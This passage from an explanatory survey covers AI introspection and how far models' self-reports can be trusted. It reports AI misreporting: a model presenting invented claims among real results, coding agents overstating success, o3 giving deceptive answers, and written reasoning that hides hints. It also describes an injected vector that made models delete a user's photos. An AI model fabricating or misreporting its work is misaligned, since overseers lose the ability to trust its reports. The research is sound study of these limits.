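Models also respond to correction differently from H.S., who rejected the suggestion that she was remembering an image. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Claude Fable 5 presented three invented claims about a research project alongside accurate tables of results, in the same confident tone. After the user pointed out inconsistencies and the source files were checked, the model wrote, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." The model admitted this only after being challenged,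 so the admission is poor evidence that it had detected the problem earlier.

### Checking inputs and keeping logs

A model may not detect that an input is missing, so the software around it should check. For images, the software can confirm that the request contains image data before the model answers. It should not rely on text that mentions an attachment, since that text can be wrong and makes the model more likely to describe an image it never received.

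An image that does not fit the question is harder to detect than a missing one. Miah and colleagues built a check that uses a separate model to measure how well parts of the image match the words of the question. Three-quarters of their test inputs had an unsuitable image, so a system that answered everything would wrongly answer 75% of inputs. Without the check, the 14 models wrongly answered between 57.3% and 75% of inputs. The check reduced this to 7.5%, and also using the models' own classifications of the image reduced it to between 5.9% and 7.2%.

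The check also appears to reject many suitable images. The simpler version misclassified 16.5% of all inputs, and wrongly accepted images account for 7.5 points of that. It recognised nearly all the black images, so most of the other 9 points were probably suitable images that it rejected. Only a quarter of the inputs had a suitable image, so it may have withheld answers to as many as 36% of the questions that the models could properly have answered. The check also has trouble telling one chest X-ray from another. When the researchers trained the combined version without one set of chest X-ray questions and then tested it on them, it accepted about a third of the unsuitable images.

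Another method is to ask the same question with and without the image and compare the answers. If they barely differ, the image probably did not contribute to the answer. Asadi and colleagues report that a companion study used such comparisons in a system for reading heart scans and other cardiac data, and reduced the system's mirage rate to zero without making its diagnoses less accurate. The individual models in the system still produced mirages when used alone.

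The evidence supports labelling every tool failure as an error and making sure that a tool has run before the model writes its final answer. Prompts that demand a strict format should allow the model to say that something is missing. Training also matters, since o3 often gave deceptive answers even when it received errors.

A log kept by the software, which the model cannot edit, would show when a model falsely claims to have run code. It would be less useful against other false reports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified 339 claims from coding agents, models that write and change software, and found that 69.3% overstated how far the task had succeeded. Only 13.3% misreported a measurement, an action or the result of a check. An agent may have edited a file and run a test, then claimed without good grounds that a feature works. The log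 would confirm the edit and the test but not whether the feature works, so someone would still have to try it. In one case, an agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14. Listing the files showed that there were ten.

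## AI models that describe their own processing

A model can also give a false account of a calculation it got right. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But they had traced the calculation inside the model and found that it used a different method.

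### How Claude added 36 and 59

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to choose the next word. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues built a more readable substitute for parts of Claude out of "features", each of which becomes active for a recognisable kind of input or output. They then traced which features led to an answer.

Claude added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. One estimated the size of the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to reach "near 92". The other used a kind of memorised table to find that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The researchers found the same features at work in the conversation where Claude said it had carried the 1.

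The researchers also checked that the table affects what the model writes. In a journal citation where Claude had to work out a year, the same feature for 6 and 9 was active. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the table supplies the last digit. The substitute copies the model imperfectly and gives the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, so they could have missed another route. But Claude's explanation leaves out the two they found.

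Like the model, the split-brain patient P.S. gave a plausible reason that was not the real one when he said he had chosen a shovel to clean out a chicken shed. Both answers drew on general knowledge, his of chicken sheds and the model's of school arithmetic. Both can also be read charitably. For example, "How did you get that?" can be a request for a way to reach 95, and carrying the 1 is a correct way.

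The two errors have different causes. Surgery had kept information about the snow scene from reaching the part of P.S.'s brain that produced speech. Claude has no comparable disconnection, since a model of this kind can draw on its earlier activations when it writes its next answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to add and learned to explain addition by separate processes. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe how people add on paper. Nothing in that training required the explanation to match the model's own method.

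People also cannot describe how their brains retrieve "15" when they see 6 + 9, so it is unsurprising that Claude could not describe its features. This makes the shoppers who praised the knit of identical stockings a closer comparison to Claude than P.S. is. Like the shoppers, Claude could have said that it didn't know.

### Concept injection

To find out whether a model can ever report its own internal states, researchers need to know what state it is in. Jack Lindsey, who led the arithmetic study, solved this problem by creating the state himself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), he describes a technique called concept injection:

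1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer just before it replies.
2. Subtract the average activations for the same prompt with other words. What remains is a pattern, or vector, that roughly represents bread.
3. Start a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into it, and ask whether it detects one.
4. While the model reads the question and answers, add the bread vector to its activations, multiplied by a number that sets the strength.

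The prompt is the same whether or not the researcher injects anything, so the model cannot find the answer there. Naming bread would prove little, because a model with a bread vector added tends to bring up bread anyway. Lindsey therefore counted a success only if the model reported detecting something before it mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the injection was at the best layer and strength. The publicly released versions of Claude gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injections did not make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so a general bias toward "yes" does not explain its successes. The result depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, just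 two of 50 answers suggested that the model had detected the injection.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one with the swapped photographs. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's own reply and then asked whether the word was intended. The model normally described it as an accident. If he had also injected the vector for "bread" earlier in the conversation, the model more often described the word as intended, and sometimes gave a made-up reason for it. Injecting the vector after the word had no similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations and not just on the text. This is some evidence of access to an internal state, even though that access led to a false answer.

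### Detecting that something is wrong, but not what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B claimed to detect an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers, and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither gave a false alarm in a few dozen trials without an injection. But both models named the right concept at most 14% of the time at every layer.

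The wrong guesses had little to do with what the researchers had injected. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own judgements.

Their controls show that a "yes" may partly reflect a general bias towards answering "yes". At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better settings, it also said in 29% of cases that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect injections into itself more often than it made any of these other claims, so bias does not explain the whole effect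 at that setting. Bias may explain the whole effect in smaller models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that a general shift towards "yes" fully explained small open models' claims to detect an injected thought.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Uzay Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism, mainly in the open model Gemma 3 27B. By default, certain features in the later layers push the model to answer "no". Other features, in layers soon after the injection, respond to it and suppress the first group, which allows the model to answer "yes". Naming the concept relies on largely separate processing in later layers, which fits the finding about apples.

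Before its makers trained it to be an assistant, Gemma did not have this mechanism and claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Training another model, OLMo, to imitate good answers did not produce the ability, which appeared when the model was trained to prefer the better of two answers.

Training may also have taught models not to report some of what they can detect. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. As in the dispute about the blindsight patient GY, a looser response criterion could explain this: Gemma may have become more likely to answer "yes" without becoming better at telling when something was there. On the signal detection model described earlier, 63.8% and 7.3% correspond to a sensitivity of about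 1.8. At the same sensitivity, a criterion that gave a detection rate of 10.8% would produce a false alarm about once in 850 trials, so a test might well record none.

### Is this introspection or a reaction to anything odd?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that only the injected trials in Lindsey's design were unusual, so a model that reacted to anything odd would do just as well as one that monitored its own states. They therefore added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported injections in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart.

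This is good evidence that the models do not recognise injections as such, but weaker evidence that they do not monitor their states at all, because a strange prompt also changes a model's activations. A model could detect an unusual state and misidentify its source, as H.S. did if she had imagery. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could genuinely monitor its states without identifying their source. Their deeper objection is that accurate reports do not show that a model represents its states *as* its own. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size could be just as accurate.

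Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, report evidence against that particular rule. They showed three small open models ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of the words or at none, and asked the models which word it was. The models chose the right word on 44% to 66% of injected trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the words. The researchers had selected concepts that worked well beforehand, so these rates overstate how well the models do in general. But the models did worse than chance when the researchers injected random vectors of the same size, so they were not responding to size alone.

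Zou and colleagues then replaced the output of selected attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. One small group, which they call gate heads, affected whether the model reported an injection. One or two "router" heads in a later layer affected which word it chose. When the researchers combined the gate output from a trial with an injection at one word with the router output from a trial with an injection at another, the model usually chose the word from the router's trial. When they reset the gate heads to their normal state, the model tended to answer "none" even though the router heads still carried the location. Zou and colleagues count this as introspection because the report depends on an internal change and does not merely translate it into words. Singh and colleagues would want evidence that some part of the mechanism represents the model's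 own state, and it is unclear whether the heads do.

### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

People have privileged access to their own minds if they can know their states in a way that others cannot. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to rely on your expression, your words or a medical test. This idea suggests a way to test AI models without injection. If a model has privileged access to itself, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model given the same evidence.

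In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether models can predict their own behaviour. They asked models questions such as what the second character of their answer to a given prompt would be, then gave them the prompt and checked. Before training on this task, models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Training on their own past behaviour improved their accuracy, with GPT-4o rising from 32.6% to 49.4% on new sets of questions. The researchers also trained models to predict each other. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did after training on Llama's behaviour, although GPT-4o was generally more capable. The advantage did not extend to harder tasks, such as predicting features of a story the model would write.

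A model may predict its own behavior well without introspecting, because it is more similar to itself than any other model is. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) controlled for this similarity with 21 open models, some of which were near-twins that differed only in the random numbers from which their training started. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to a grammatical sentence compared with an ungrammatical one, then asked the model which sentence was better. The more similar two models were, the more closely one's answers matched the other's probabilities, but a model's answers matched its own probabilities no more closely than those of a similar model.

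The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and Song and colleagues did not. But GPT-4o and Llama are very different models, so similarity could account for some or all of the 17 points. Even if it does not, Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might predict its answer by working it out internally and then reading off the second character. That would be a kind of access outsiders lack, but it would not require the model to monitor anything, just as a person might predict that they would choose the soup just by imagining the menu.

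Later results remain mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped predict that behaviour better than other models' explanations did, even when the other models were stronger. But the other models came from different families, so similarity may again have helped. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would change their own answers and each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

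Some apparent successes depend on evidence that anyone could use. A model can say whether its "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, was high or low when it wrote a sentence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compared such reports with the guesses of other models that read the same sentence, and found that the reports followed the text's style, not the setting. Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments where models learn to predict labels computed from their own activations. A simple classifier given only the input did as well. When the researchers removed the connection between the labels and the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the most common label.

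### States that affect behaviour but not reports

A model can also fail to report a state that is clearly present. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) injected a pain vector into two versions of Qwen2.5 and one of Llama 3.1. Other researchers had extracted the vector by comparing descriptions of pain with descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. Each model answered an ordinary question while the vector was active, then had to say whether anything had changed and choose from pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing. Since the vector could alter the wording of the first answer, Ferrara compared these reports with reports the same model gave after seeing only the altered text.

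The models almost never reported the state. The largest, Qwen2.5-32B, named pain in none of 2,880 trials. Asking while the vector was still active made little difference. But a probe trained on the activations just before the report distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. The vector also changed the model's behavior. When the model had to choose between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted them in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain vector and in 16% to 29% with the sadness vector.

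Calling the vector "pain" does not show that the models felt anything, and the name may not fit. When Ferrara had models complete the phrase "I feel:" with the vector active, they often wrote words such as "guilty" and "ashamed", but none of the 160 completions he collected with various vectors mentioned physical pain. A model could therefore be right not to choose "pain". But it could still have reported a change, and Qwen2.5-32B in its original form reported every time that nothing had changed.

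The result resembles GY's correct guesses about patterns he denied seeing, since in both cases information affected behaviour but did not appear in the report. But GY did well in forced choices, while Ferrara's models, also given forced choices with no option of "nothing", did not pick out pain any better than their altered text would allow. So caution cannot fully explain the result. It may explain some other cases, because Lederman and Mahowald found that when their models denied an injection, the signal for "yes" in the middle layers had often been far stronger than usual before later layers suppressed it.

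A model may be unable to report information that a probe can read from its activations. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, disturbed its activations at one of them, and asked it which one. Early in training, a probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of this training, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. Before any training, when the network's weights were random, the probe was already right 37.2% of the time.

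A random network has no monitor, so the probe found only a trace left by the disturbance. To use such a trace, a model needs a further process that connects it to the answer. That process can be very selective. When Rubin and colleagues disturbed the finished model at a slightly later layer, its accuracy dropped from 89.6% to 37.7%.

### How far written reasoning can be trusted

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but questions about their hidden states still matter because this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer always came first. The models then tended to choose the first option on new questions, but generally gave other reasons when asked to explain their choices. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which researchers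 planted hints in the prompt. The models used the hints but mentioned doing so in their written reasoning in only a minority of cases.

Researchers can draw a firmer conclusion from these experiments than from the one with the students who named Tide, because they can run the same model on the same question with and without the hint. If the model's answer changes, they know that the hint affected it.

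Written reasoning can still be useful despite these omissions. A model reads its own earlier steps, so on a long problem they may help it reach the answer even if they don't mention everything that influenced it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that explanations can also help people predict what a model will do. But an explanation can be useful for prediction and still be wrong about the process. Someone who believed Claude's claim that it carried the 1 would correctly expect it to answer 95. They would go wrong only when predicting its mistakes, since a model that estimates the size of a sum and looks up the last digit may fail on different problems from a person who carries.

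### What a working self-monitor would need

Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness and the tests of privileged access suggest three requirements for a self-monitor.

The first requirement is accuracy, which means the model should report a state when it is present and not otherwise. Claude's account of how it adds numbers fails this, and so do the reports in Ferrara's experiment, which miss nearly every injected state. Opus 4.1 meets it only in part, since it raised no false alarms but missed about four injected states in five.

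A model's introspective report must be accurate and also depend causally on the state it describes. A model may correctly say that it is a language model only because its training text said so. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) finds that training a model on deliberately altered states reduces reports that are accurate because they draw on something correlated with the state. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that researchers need evidence about the mechanism as well as correct answers. The basic check is to change the state while keeping the input text fixed and see whether the report changes too.

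Finally, the model must have access to its own state that outsiders lack. The temperature reports fail this condition because anyone could judge the style of the sentence. A fair test would compare the model with a closely related one that has seen the same text and the same examples of its behaviour, since a very different model is too easy to outperform. "Outsiders" must mean those who see only the text, because researchers who can read the activations may learn more about the model's state than its reports reveal, as Ferrara did with a probe.

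A system could meet all three requirements without having any experience. It might even lack awareness of its states in the higher-order theorist's sense, which requires representing *oneself* as being in a state. Lindsey's definition includes a similar condition, that the report must come from an internal representation of the state as a state. He says that his experiments do not demonstrate this directly.

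Ferrara came close to building a monitor that meets the three requirements. He trained a small addition to the 7B and 8B models on 80 tasks to report the injected state, keeping the text identical so that the state could be identified only from the activations. It was right on all 40 new tasks. But when he trained such reporters on some states and tested them on others, they mostly answered "nothing" or named a similar state from their training. This limits their value, because a developer who already knows which state to look for can train a probe to find it. A self-monitor would be most useful for states nobody had thought to look for, so researchers should test it on states absent from its training.
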